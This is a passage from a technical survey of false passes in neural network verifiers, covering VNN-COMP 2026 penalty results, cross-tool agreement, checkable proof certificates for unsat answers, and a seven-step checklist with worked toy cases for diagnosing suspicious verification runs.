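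Li and Nguyen started with 350 queries from four VNN-COMP benchmarks, all solvable within one or two minutes. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on all four, and Marabou and nnenum on the two with fully connected networks. For comparison, they also made versions with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. On the MNIST networks, the rewriting increased α,β-CROWN's median running time by only 10%, but in the worst case the verifier took about 150 times as long. On the convolutional networks, 55 of the rewritten queries timed out, and only seven of these could be solved within 20 minutes.

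None of the four verifiers returned sat on one version of a query and unsat on another. nnenum sometimes crashed on a rewritten network even though it had solved the original and the comparison version, which points to a bug but not a false pass. The lack of contradictions is mildly reassuring, but this check can't find a contradiction when a verifier times out, and it misses a false pass that occurs both before and after the rewriting.

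ReluSplitter chooses its offsets with bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library in which SoundnessBench exposed the average-pooling bug. A wrong bound wouldn't invalidate the test, because the rewritten network computes the same function for any offset. It could only make the new query easier than intended. Rounding is a bigger concern. The original and rewritten networks are equal in exact arithmetic but may differ slightly in floating point, so contradictory verdicts on a property with almost no margin may not be due to a bug in the verifier.

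### Settling disagreements

If one verifier returns sat and another returns unsat on the same query, at least one of them is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023), a method for finding bugs in verifiers, runs the network on the claimed counterexample to determine which. If the counterexample is valid, the other verifier gave a false pass. If it is invalid, *DelBugV* treats the verifier that returned sat as faulty and uses the other as a reference. This second step is less reliable, because an invalid counterexample doesn't rule out a valid one elsewhere in the input box.

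VNN-COMP 2026 kept the scoring of earlier years, with 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one, and zero for a timeout or an unknown. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to prove it. The organisers ignored the outputs that a tool reported with its counterexample and recomputed them from the input.

The penalty looks severe, but it deters false passes only if somebody is likely to refute them. Suppose a pass is false with probability $r$, and another entrant refutes a false pass with probability $q$. The expected score is

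$$10(1 - qr) - 150\,qr = 10 - 160\,qr,$$

which is positive whenever $qr$ is below 1/16. If every false pass is refuted, a team gains on average only by reporting passes that are at least 94% likely to be true. If only one in ten is refuted, guessing pays even when 60% of the guesses are false. The results tables also never give a tool less than zero for a whole benchmark, so a tool that can't solve any of its queries has nothing to lose by guessing. There is no sign that any team did this.

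Penalties can lead developers to fix their verifiers. NeuralSAT's project page, for example, reports that the team has fixed the bugs behind its unsound results at VNN-COMP 2023.

### Counterexamples that almost work

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the query's constraints by a small fixed tolerance, because tools and inference software round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints can turn an unsat query into a sat one. Sat and unsat could then both count as correct answers to the same query.

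For the example network with centre (0.7, 0.3), class 0 required and ε = 0.14999, the lowest margin in the box is 0.00002, so the property holds and unsat is correct. If each input may lie outside the box by up to 0.0001, $x_1 - x_2$ can fall to 0.09982, which is below 0.1, and class 2 wins. One tool could therefore return a counterexample that is valid under the relaxed rule even though another tool had a valid proof of the property.

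The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie in the region exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions and compare the outputs with the query. If the outputs meet the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute other tools' passes. If they miss by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute other tools' passes.

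Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. In the same example, the corner (0.55001, 0.44999) lies inside the box, and class 2 trails class 0 there by 0.00002. A tool that returns this corner as a counterexample gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property. The tolerance is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the outputs. The scores of the competition's ACAS Xu networks have been divided by 373.95, so the tolerance corresponds to about 0.037 on the original scale.

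Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. The fixed software makes the verdict on a borderline counterexample reproducible, but the verdict might still differ on another computer.

### The penalties of 2026

The report on the 2026 competition lists 1,135 penalties in the regular track. Its table combines wrong results with missing counterexamples, so a tool's total is not its number of false passes. The detailed results show where the penalties arose:

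| Verifier | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate didn't pass every property, although its total might suggest that it did. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, 418 of the 1,080 properties hold. A program that always answered unsat would have received credit for all 418, but Agate received credit for 162. It received no credit for any sat answer on any benchmark, which fits its developer's explanation that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. That bug may not explain every penalty, because at least 14 were for properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. Agate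 probably also claimed counterexamples where none existed, and one reason may be that its parser didn't yet support strict inequalities.

For some other tools, the counts help distinguish false passes from invalid counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, 47 properties fail, and ACT gave valid counterexamples for 46 of them, so at most one of its three penalties there was for a false pass and at least two were for invalid counterexamples. On the distribution-shift benchmark, all seven of ACT's penalties were on properties that fail, and each could be for a false pass or an invalid counterexample.

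SobolBox's two penalties were also on properties that fail. Both were probably for false passes, because SobolBox bases its unsat answers on sampled outputs. It passed nine other queries in the same benchmark without a penalty, but α,β-CROWN could prove only eight of those. The ninth pass earned 10 points, although it may also be false.

The penalties on safeNLP are harder to interpret. At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 were on properties that fail, but each of those could be for either a false pass or an invalid counterexample. The stricter rule for inputs may have contributed, because 0.6 becomes about 0.60000002 in single precision, so a counterexample at the very edge of a box can end up just outside it. Without its safeNLP penalties, NeuralSAT would have narrowly beaten PyRAT to third place.

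A lack of penalties can also mislead. ACT passed all 200 queries about vision transformers without a penalty, while α,β-CROWN passed 123. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, however, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Marabou's perfect result on the same transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the transformer benchmark can't show whether its passes are correct, because the benchmark's creators removed the images with known counterexamples. If α,β-CROWN's passes are correct, at most 77 of ACT's are false. The obvious next step is to run ACT on SoundnessBench's original vision transformers, which have planted counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues don't say whether ACT's own bound check was running during the competition.

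ACT's result also lowered the other tools' scores, because the organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. α,β-CROWN therefore got 61.5.

### Results on the two benchmarks built to test verifiers

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench give the clearest evidence about false passes in 2026. The table lists credited passes, valid counterexamples and penalties, in that order. A dash means the report lists no result.

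| Verifier | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 |
| Bright | 50 / 50 / 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| ACT | 1 / 50 / 0 | – |
| NNV | 0 / 50 / 0 | – |
| n2v | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 49 / 0 | – |
| nnenum | 3 / 28 / 0 | – |
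| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| Agate | 1 / 0 / 42 | – |

On SAT ReLU, CORA's one penalty must be for a satisfiable formula, because CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable ones. SuperSimple's 14 penalties could be for satisfiable or unsatisfiable formulas.

α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 properties in SoundnessBench, and a pass on any of those would have been penalized. The credited passes of all the other tools must therefore be among the remaining 15. Five tools passed 14 of these, so 14 or 15 of the properties probably hold. This makes the benchmark a better test than the 2025 version, in which every query was sat, because a tool now has to tell true properties from false ones.

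Verifiers missed most of the planted counterexamples in the original SoundnessBench, but α,β-CROWN found at least 45 in 2026. Its search therefore did well, but this left hardly any false properties on which to test its proof engine. The results of CORA and PyRAT are better evidence about a proof engine. CORA found none of the 45 counterexamples and PyRAT found only seven, yet neither gave a false pass, and both could prove true properties on the same benchmark. This evidence is still limited because it comes from only two networks.

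NeuralSAT's developers have reason to investigate its eight penalties. At least seven were on queries with valid counterexamples, so each of those was either a false pass or a failed attempt to report a counterexample.

ReluSplitter was also the source of a 120-query benchmark in 2026. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, 96 as unsat and 24 as sat, and only Agate received penalties.

### What agreement proves

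When several verifiers pass the same query, their agreement is stronger evidence if the tools have less in common. If two tools each give a false pass on 1% of false properties, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass one false property in 10,000. If half of each tool's errors come from a library that both use, both will wrongly pass about one in 200.

Verifiers often share libraries. Zhou and colleagues found an average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA that made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agree on false passes. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all list Gurobi as a requirement for at least some benchmarks, and ACT and nnenum can use it.

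Tools can also share ideas or developers. Bright has its own code, but it implements the same published bounding methods as α,β-CROWN. The team behind NNV wrote n2v as its successor, and Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak worked on both nnenum and Vibecheck. The 13 entrants of 2026 therefore provide far fewer than 13 independent checks. CORA would be a better check on α,β-CROWN than NeuralSAT would, because it encloses the outputs in a different family of shapes and runs in MATLAB. If the query itself is wrong, α,β-CROWN and CORA would still give the same wrong answer.

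Developers also tune their tools on the same instances. Many benchmarks return each year, and the organisers publish the results. A team has reason to look for a bug when its tool disagrees with last year's winner, but not when both tools make the same mistake. Agreement on published benchmarks therefore overstates how often the tools would agree, and be right, on a new network. In 2025, participants had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public, which limits this tuning but doesn't prevent it. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning and a more rigorous evaluation of soundness in future competitions.

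### Vibecheck

Vibecheck shows how much these checks can establish about a verifier that people didn't write by hand. Wehbe and Bak built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition with no penalties. The description of the tool lists its techniques, from bound propagation to a new search procedure on graphics processors, but doesn't cover how Wehbe and Bak tested it. For the development process, it refers to a blog post by Bak.

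The organisers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples, so these need no further support. For its 1,947 passes, the best evidence is agreement with α,β-CROWN, which can be estimated from the published counts. On the Tiny ImageNet benchmark, for example, 161 queries have no known counterexample and each tool passed 139 of them, so at least 117 passes must be shared. Summed over all benchmarks, these minimums come to 1,751 shared passes, or 90% of Vibecheck's passes. The two tools have separate code, but Vibecheck optimises some of its bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN and also uses Gurobi. Nobody has shown how far code written by a language model is independent of the public verifiers the model may have learned from.

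Vibecheck's lack of penalties is weaker evidence that its proofs are sound than it seems. A false property tests the proof engine only if Vibecheck's search misses the counterexample, and on SAT ReLU the search found all 50. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN's counts imply at least 22 false properties that Vibecheck neither refuted nor passed. Fourteen of them concern traffic-sign networks, on which Vibecheck proved nothing, so they are little test of its proofs. Even if the other eight were independent, seeing no false passes among them would be compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 31% on properties of this kind.

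## Proofs of unsat answers that a separate program can check

A proof certificate can confirm that a pass is correct, which concrete runs, altered queries and comparisons between tools cannot do. A short, separate program checks the reasoning in the certificate. Even if the verifier has bugs, the checker will reject a wrong unsat answer, because no valid certificate for it exists. The user has to trust only the checker and its assumptions.

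### A contradiction by hand

The query for case A asks, among other things, whether class 2 can win somewhere in the box, which requires $y_0 \le 0.1$. Suppose the ReLU behind $y_0$ is on, so $y_0 = x_1 - x_2$. A counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

$$x_1 \ge 0.6, \qquad -x_2 \ge -0.4, \qquad x_2 - x_1 \ge -0.1.$$

Adding them gives $0 \ge 0.1$, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. Anyone can check the addition without knowing how the verifier found it.

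Farkas' lemma guarantees that a contradiction of this kind exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, although some constraints may first need multiplying by suitable numbers. Isac and colleagues use a version for constraints in the form that Marabou works with, which is a list of equations $Av = 0$ and a lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $u_i$ for each variable $v_i$. These have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers $w$, one for each equation, such that

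$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0, \qquad \text{where } c = A^{\top} w.$$

The numbers $c_i$ are the coefficients left after multiplying the equations by $w$ and adding them up. Any solution would make $\sum c_i v_i$ equal to zero, but the left-hand side of the formula is the largest value this sum can reach within the bounds, and it is negative.

In the example, the only equation is $x_1 - x_2 - y_0 = 0$, and $y_0$ lies between 0 and 0.1. The certificate is the single number $w = -1$, which makes the sum $-x_1 + x_2 + y_0$. This sum is at most $-0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = -0.1$.

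Any other negative number would also work here. A verifier can compute $w$ with rounding errors and still produce a valid proof, as long as the checker's own sum is below zero. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, so that nobody has to trust the solver that found them.

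### One contradiction for each case

A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier splits on whether it is on or off, and the certificate becomes a tree. Isac and colleagues give a small example with inputs $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The network computes

$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1), \quad b_2 = -2f_1, \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_2), \quad y = f_2.$$

The query asks whether $y$ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

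| ReLU phases | Contradiction | Stored in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| First off | $b_1 \le 0$, but $b_1 \ge 2 - 1 = 1$ | (−1, 0, 0) |
| First on, second off | $f_2 = 0$, but $f_2 \ge 0.25$ | the name $f_2$ |
| Both on | $b_2 \ge 0$, but $b_2 \le -2$ | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last leaf has the three linear equations above plus $f_1 = b_1$ and $f_2 = b_2$. The stored multipliers combine them into $b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$. Since $x_1$ is at least 2 and $x_2$ is at most 1, $b_2$ is at most −2.

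The checker walks through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that each split covers both phases of a ReLU in the query, and that each leaf's multipliers give a contradiction. If a verifier lost a piece of the box while splitting, the tree would have a gap and the checker would reject it.

The check also rules out a false pass on a misclassified input. Every input switches each ReLU on or off, so it belongs to at least one leaf. In case C the centre is a counterexample, so it satisfies all the constraints in its leaf, and no multipliers can derive a contradiction from them. A verifier that passes case C therefore can't produce a valid certificate for the query, whatever bug caused the pass.

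Real verifiers also tighten the bounds on their variables many thousands of times during a search. Storing a separate proof for each tightening would fill the memory, so Isac and colleagues keep one list of multipliers for each current bound and update it when the bound changes. Some tightenings use the ReLU itself. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. Multipliers alone can't prove this, so the certificate records it as a lemma, and the checker accepts only lemmas justified by a fixed list of rules.

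Certificates can still be huge, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A sat answer needs only one input as evidence. Isac and colleagues point out that finding similarly short proofs for every unsat answer would settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP equals coNP.

### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added this mechanism to Marabou and tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries. The proof trees for those 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected 77 of them. It accepted every leaf for 97 queries. Of the other 16, nine had one rejected leaf, five had two, one had three and one had 55.

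When the checker rejects a leaf, the leaf's multipliers don't prove it unsat, but the unsat answer may still be right. Isac and colleagues gave all 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that is slower but more precise, and it showed each one to be unsat in under 20 seconds. This means all 113 of Marabou's answers were correct, so the experiment never tested the checker on a false pass.

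Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. The true overhead is probably higher, because Marabou ran without several of its bound-tightening components, which could not yet record proofs.

Marabou's preprocessing could not record proofs either, but it remained enabled and ran before the proof began. The certificate therefore starts from the simplified query, and the checker does not verify the simplification. If Marabou's false pass on constant inputs came from preprocessing, as seems plausible, such a certificate might not have exposed it.

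Later work has made certificates smaller and more useful. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the proofs to speed up the search. When a leaf closes, the method works out which ReLU phases the contradiction depends on, and the verifier then skips every other case with the same phases. In the small example, the contradiction in the top row depends only on the first ReLU being off, so the verifier never has to split that case on the second. On several benchmarks, this made the search two to three times as fast as a similar approach.

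### A checker with its own proof

When a verifier produces a certificate, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's checker is far simpler than Marabou, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is C++ code inside the same program. Nobody had proved it correct, and it used floating-point arithmetic.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover in which programmers can both run a program and prove theorems about it. The 2024 version came with proofs of the mathematics behind the algorithm, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

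*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query at its root has no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, Farkas' lemma rules out a solution. At a split, any solution to the parent query would also solve one of its two child queries, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none.

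The theorem needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that a contradiction rules out a solution. The harder half guarantees that a contradiction exists for every unsat leaf. If the verifier fails to find one, the user doesn't get a certificate, but doesn't get a false pass either.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and robot controllers with 32. They kept only the proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which left 276 for the first benchmark and 180 for the second. Both the C++ checker and the Imandra checker accepted all of them. The table gives average times in seconds.

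| Benchmark | Marabou solves the query | C++ check | Imandra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The Imandra check therefore takes almost five times as long as the verification itself, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ check. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and storing data in simple lists cause most of the difference. The lists, at least, could be replaced with faster structures.

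The theorem doesn't yet cover the lemmas about ReLU bounds, which larger queries depend on. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but nobody has proved that part of it sound, and Marabou ran without them in this experiment. Marabou also produces no proofs for smooth functions such as sigmoid. The vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2023 contain softmax, so Marabou's perfect result on them could not have come with certificates of this kind, and a rule that counted only certified passes would have excluded all 200 of its passes.

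### A format for several verifiers

Marabou's certificates depend on how Marabou solves linear constraints. In 2025, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, proposed a format for any verifier that splits on neurons. They call it APTP, for "activation pattern tree proof". The file lists the combinations of ReLU phases at which the verifier closed a case. For the three-leaf example above, with `N_1` and `N_2` as the inputs of the two ReLUs, the main part would be:

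```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The proof file contains no weights, because the checker takes them from the ONNX file. It also contains no multipliers, so the checker itself has to show that each leaf is impossible. To do this, the checker writes the leaf as a mixed-integer program and gives it to Gurobi.

Designers of SAT solvers, which handle formulas of true-or-false variables, face a similar choice between proof formats. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a checker for the DRAT format has to search for the earlier steps that justify each new one. The LRAT format names those steps, so its checker doesn't have to search and is small enough to verify. Marabou's certificates resemble LRAT in this respect, and APTP resembles DRAT. APTP files are compact and easy for a verifier to write, but their checker does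 more work and depends on a large commercial solver.

The benchmark has 400 properties, 25 for each of eight fully connected and eight convolutional networks with up to 3,920 neurons. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, NeuralSAT and the new checker together completed 363 of them, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. Much of that gap could come from NeuralSAT being the faster verifier. Duong and colleagues therefore also compared the checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. Marabou's checker took 204 seconds on average and 785 at most, and theirs took 9 and 38. (Their slides label the 204 and the 9 as medians and give means of 4 and 3 seconds. The labels must be swapped, because one check of 785 seconds among 54 already puts the mean above 14.)

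The checker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs across two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. In its best configuration, NeuralSAT produced proof trees with an average of 95 leaves and about 601 undecided ReLUs per leaf, while α,β-CROWN's trees had 230 leaves and 414 undecided ReLUs per leaf. Some proofs fail because leaves with many undecided ReLUs are hard for Gurobi to solve.

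All 400 properties were chosen because they hold, so these results measure how many valid proofs the checker accepts, not whether it rejects invalid ones. A user could test that by deleting a leaf from a proof or by supplying a proof tree for a property known to be false.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes its checking algorithm in the abstract as proven correct, but this guarantee is weaker than Imandra's. The argument is on paper and assumes that Gurobi is correct. The version submitted for review also reports testing a simplified checker of about 100 lines, without the optimisations and with a stand-in for Gurobi. The test used CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, which confirmed 58 paths before it ran out of time. One of the omitted optimisations estimates bounds to decide which ReLUs never change phase, so a wrong bound could make the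 checker accept a bad proof.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using several solvers to guard against errors in Gurobi, but all three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tried gave wrong answers on a small network they had built. The paper's checker is still a useful defence against bugs in the verifier. It has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

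Neither APTP nor Marabou's proof format is ready for VNN-COMP's long-term goal of requiring proofs for unsat answers. The APTP checker handles ReLU networks without residual connections, and neither checker supports vision transformers.

### Proofs through a smaller network

Some verifiers save time by replacing the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the property holds for the smaller network, it holds for the original too. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a result could come with a certificate.

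Suppose a neuron's value stays between 0.3 and 0.4 throughout the input region, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. The verifier CORA can delete the neuron and add the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 to the next layer's sum. For each input in the region, the smaller network gives a range of outputs that contains the original network's output.

The certificate has two parts. One proves that the smaller network covers the original, which in the example means proving that the neuron stays between 0.3 and 0.4. The other is an ordinary Marabou certificate for the smaller network. If the smaller network has a counterexample that isn't a counterexample for the original, the method restores some detail and tries again. It produces proofs only after a run without them has returned unsat, so it wastes little effort on failed attempts.

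Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because the networks are smaller. They describe their paper as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so the savings are still unknown.

### Proving the method sound once

Proving the verifier sound is the alternative to checking every answer, because its answers then need no certificates. Desmartin and colleagues consider such a proof close to infeasible for a mature tool, but researchers have proved the bounding rules and one small certifier sound.

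*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks bounding rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. A typical rule is the straight line above a ReLU whose input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, this is the bound $(s+4)/2$ used for the toy network of Bunel and colleagues. A proof has to cover every possible $l$ and $u$. If someone typed $s + l$ instead of $s - l$, the bound at $s = 4$ would be 0 although the ReLU's output is 4, and this one case would refute the rule. ProveSound checks the rules on a symbolic network that stands for any real one, so its results hold for any number of layers. They apply only to the rules, not to a verifier's code.

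*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, goes as far as the code. The certifier is written in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about a program along with the program itself. Like the certifier that Murray tested, it limits how fast the difference between two logits can change. For classes $i$ and $k$ in a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_n$, the limit is

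$$L_{ik} = \lVert W_1 \rVert \cdots \lVert W_{n-1} \rVert \cdot \lVert \text{row}_i(W_n) - \text{row}_k(W_n) \rVert,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. An input is robust within distance ε if its predicted class leads every other class $k$ by more than $L_{ik}\,\varepsilon$.

On the example network, the first matrix has norm 2. At (0.7, 0.3), class 0 leads class 1 by 0.4, with $L = 2\sqrt{2}$, and leads class 2 by 0.3, with $L = 2$. The method therefore certifies a circle of radius just under 0.141. The true limit is 0.212, so the certified bound is sound but conservative.

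Power iteration, a common way to estimate the norms, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the vector is stretched. The estimate can never exceed the true norm, so stopping early can make $L$ too small and cause false passes. For the first matrix of the example network, the starting vector (1, 1) gives an estimate of 0 however long the iteration runs. With $L = 0$, the certifier would call (0.7, 0.3) robust at any radius, including the one in case B. To prove the code correct formally, the programmer must use an upper bound instead.

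Even this proof relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny as an axiom. The inequality is a standard theorem, so the risk is small, but Dafny doesn't check that they stated it correctly. The proof also covers only this method, which is much simpler and more conservative than branch and bound. Any change to the code may require a new proof.

### What a checked proof leaves open

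A checker doesn't test whether the query expresses what the user meant. The faulty version of case D, with "and" in place of "or", is unsat, so its certificate is valid. A robustness property with ten classes needs nine Marabou certificates, and a script that checked only the last one would repeat the presolve bug that Troxell and colleagues found.

The checkers for Marabou's certificates start from equations that Marabou has extracted from the network file. If Marabou misread the constant 0.1 as 1, it could produce a certificate for case D that passes the check but applies to the wrong network. The APTP checker builds its own constraints from the ONNX file and the property, so it would detect the error unless its own parser made the same mistake.

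Exact arithmetic in the checker also does nothing about rounding in the deployed network, as Murray's counterexamples to exact certificates showed.

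## Finding the cause when every property passes

When every property in a run passes, it makes sense to start with the fastest checks. Running the network on one input usually takes a fraction of a second, while a proof certificate can take hours. The fastest checks also test the query file, which a second verifier or a proof checker would use without checking. Each check should use the same script, network file and settings as the original run, because any of them could be the cause.

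### Seven checks in order of cost

1. Run every centre through the exported network, meaning the ONNX file that the verifier received.

   ```
   for each query that passed:
       y = run(onnx_file, centre)
       if the predicted class is not the true label:
           if the centre lies within the query's bounds
              and y makes the output assertions true:
               print "false pass: suspect the verifier"
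           else:
               print "suspect the query or the choice of label"
   ```

   If the network classifies every centre correctly, this check finds nothing. The user should then find out whether somebody removed the misclassified inputs.

2. Check that each precondition has a point and that the box has the right size.

   ```
   for each input coordinate i:
       require lower[i] <= centre[i] <= upper[i]
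       compare upper[i] - lower[i] with 2 * radius
   ```

The second line of the loop detects a radius in the wrong units. An interval can be narrower than expected and still be correct if the script clipped it to the valid pixel range or if the property keeps its coordinate fixed.

3. Remove the output condition and expect sat.

   ```
   query = input assertions only
   require verifier(query) == sat
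   ```

If check 2 found a point, an unsat answer here suggests a fault in the verifier or in the file conversion. A sat answer doesn't rule out a trivial postcondition, so testing for one requires constant networks.

4. Submit known-false instances, some that fail at the centre and some that fail only away from it. For the first kind, take any input and require a class that the network doesn't predict there. For the second kind, start from a correctly classified centre and search along a line towards an input of another class:

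   ```
   good = centre
   bad  = any input with another predicted class
   repeat 10 times:
       middle = (good + bad) / 2
       if the network gives middle the label: good = middle
       else: bad = middle
   radius = 1.001 * largest coordinate of |bad - centre|
   ```

The box with this radius contains `bad`, so the property is false. The factor 1.001 keeps rounding from pushing `bad` just outside the box. On the example network, starting from (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the search gives a radius just above 0.15. In an image network, the nearest counterexample is usually much closer than the one on the line, so these instances are not especially hard. Published test sets contain harder ones.

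5. Turn off the preliminary attack and repeat check 4.

   ```
   for each known-false query:
       require verifier(query, attack = off) != unsat
   ```

Sat, unknown and timeout are all acceptable results here. If the attack is on, the proof engine may never run, though this varies between tools. Agate, for example, runs the attack and the proof search in parallel, according to a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues. If a tool's attack can't be turned off, the tester needs counterexamples that the attack is unlikely to find.

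6. Compare with a second tool, preferably one that shares little code with the first.

   ```
   if first == unsat and second == sat:
       run the network on the second tool's counterexample
   ```

If the counterexample is valid, the first tool's pass was false. The VNN-COMP organisers have published their evaluation platform, which runs a tool in a Docker container on an ordinary server, so setting up a second verifier should now take less work.

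7. Ask for a proof. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, gives the option for this:

   ```
   ./Marabou network.onnx property.vnnlib --prove-unsat
   ```

Marabou can't produce proofs in its split-and-conquer mode, which speeds up a query by dividing it among several workers. A robustness query needs a separate proof for each alternative. If a proof is rejected, the pass may still be correct.

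The first two checks don't use the verifier. The next three need only small queries, and most of their run time is startup. Ladner and colleagues measured startup times between 0.9 seconds (nnenum) and 10.9 seconds (ACT) for the 2026 entrants, so four tiny test cases should take less than a minute with any of them.

### Six faults, four cases

Cases A to D are a convenient first batch for checks 4 and 5. A correct verifier passes A and fails the other three. Different faults change these results in different ways, and two facts about the example network are enough to work out how. In the small box of cases A, C and D, $y_0$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, $y_1$ is 0 and $y_2$ is 0.1, so class 0 always ranks first, class 2 second and class 1 last. The larger box of case B also contains the point (0.4, 0.6), where the logits are (0, 0.2, 0.1) and class 0 ranks last.

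**An empty box.** No input satisfies any of the four queries, so all four pass.

With **"and" in place of "or"**, the query matches only points where the required class ranks last. In the small box, only class 1 ever ranks last, so C fails while A and D pass. B fails because class 0 ranks last at (0.4, 0.6).

**Only the last alternative counts.** In class order, the last rival is class 2 in cases A, B and C, and class 1 in case D. In the small box, A passes because class 2 never scores as high as class 0, C fails because class 2 always scores higher than class 1, and D passes because class 1 never scores as high as class 2. B fails because class 2 scores higher than class 0 at (0.4, 0.6).

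With **reversed inequalities**, the verifier searches for a point where the required class scores at least as high as some rival. A property then passes only if its required class scores below every rival throughout the box, so C passes and A and D fail. B fails at the centre of its box, where class 0 scores highest.

**The label comes from the prediction.** The network predicts class 0 at the common centre, so C and D become identical to A and pass. A and B already require class 0, so their verdicts don't change.

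**The radius is divided by 255.** This happens when a script written for pixels from 0 to 255 is given a radius already on a scale from 0 to 1. B's radius shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.0012, far below the 0.15 at which the property starts to fail, so B passes. A still holds in the smaller box. C and D fail at the centre whatever the radius.

| Fault | A | B | C | D | Cases that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
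| None | pass | fail | fail | fail | – |
| Empty box | pass | pass | pass | pass | B, C, D |
| "And" for "or" | pass | fail | fail | pass | D |
| Only the last alternative counts | pass | fail | fail | pass | D |
| Inequalities reversed | fail | fail | pass | fail | A, C |
| Label taken from the prediction | pass | fail | pass | pass | C, D |
| Radius divided by 255 | pass | pass | fail | fail | B |

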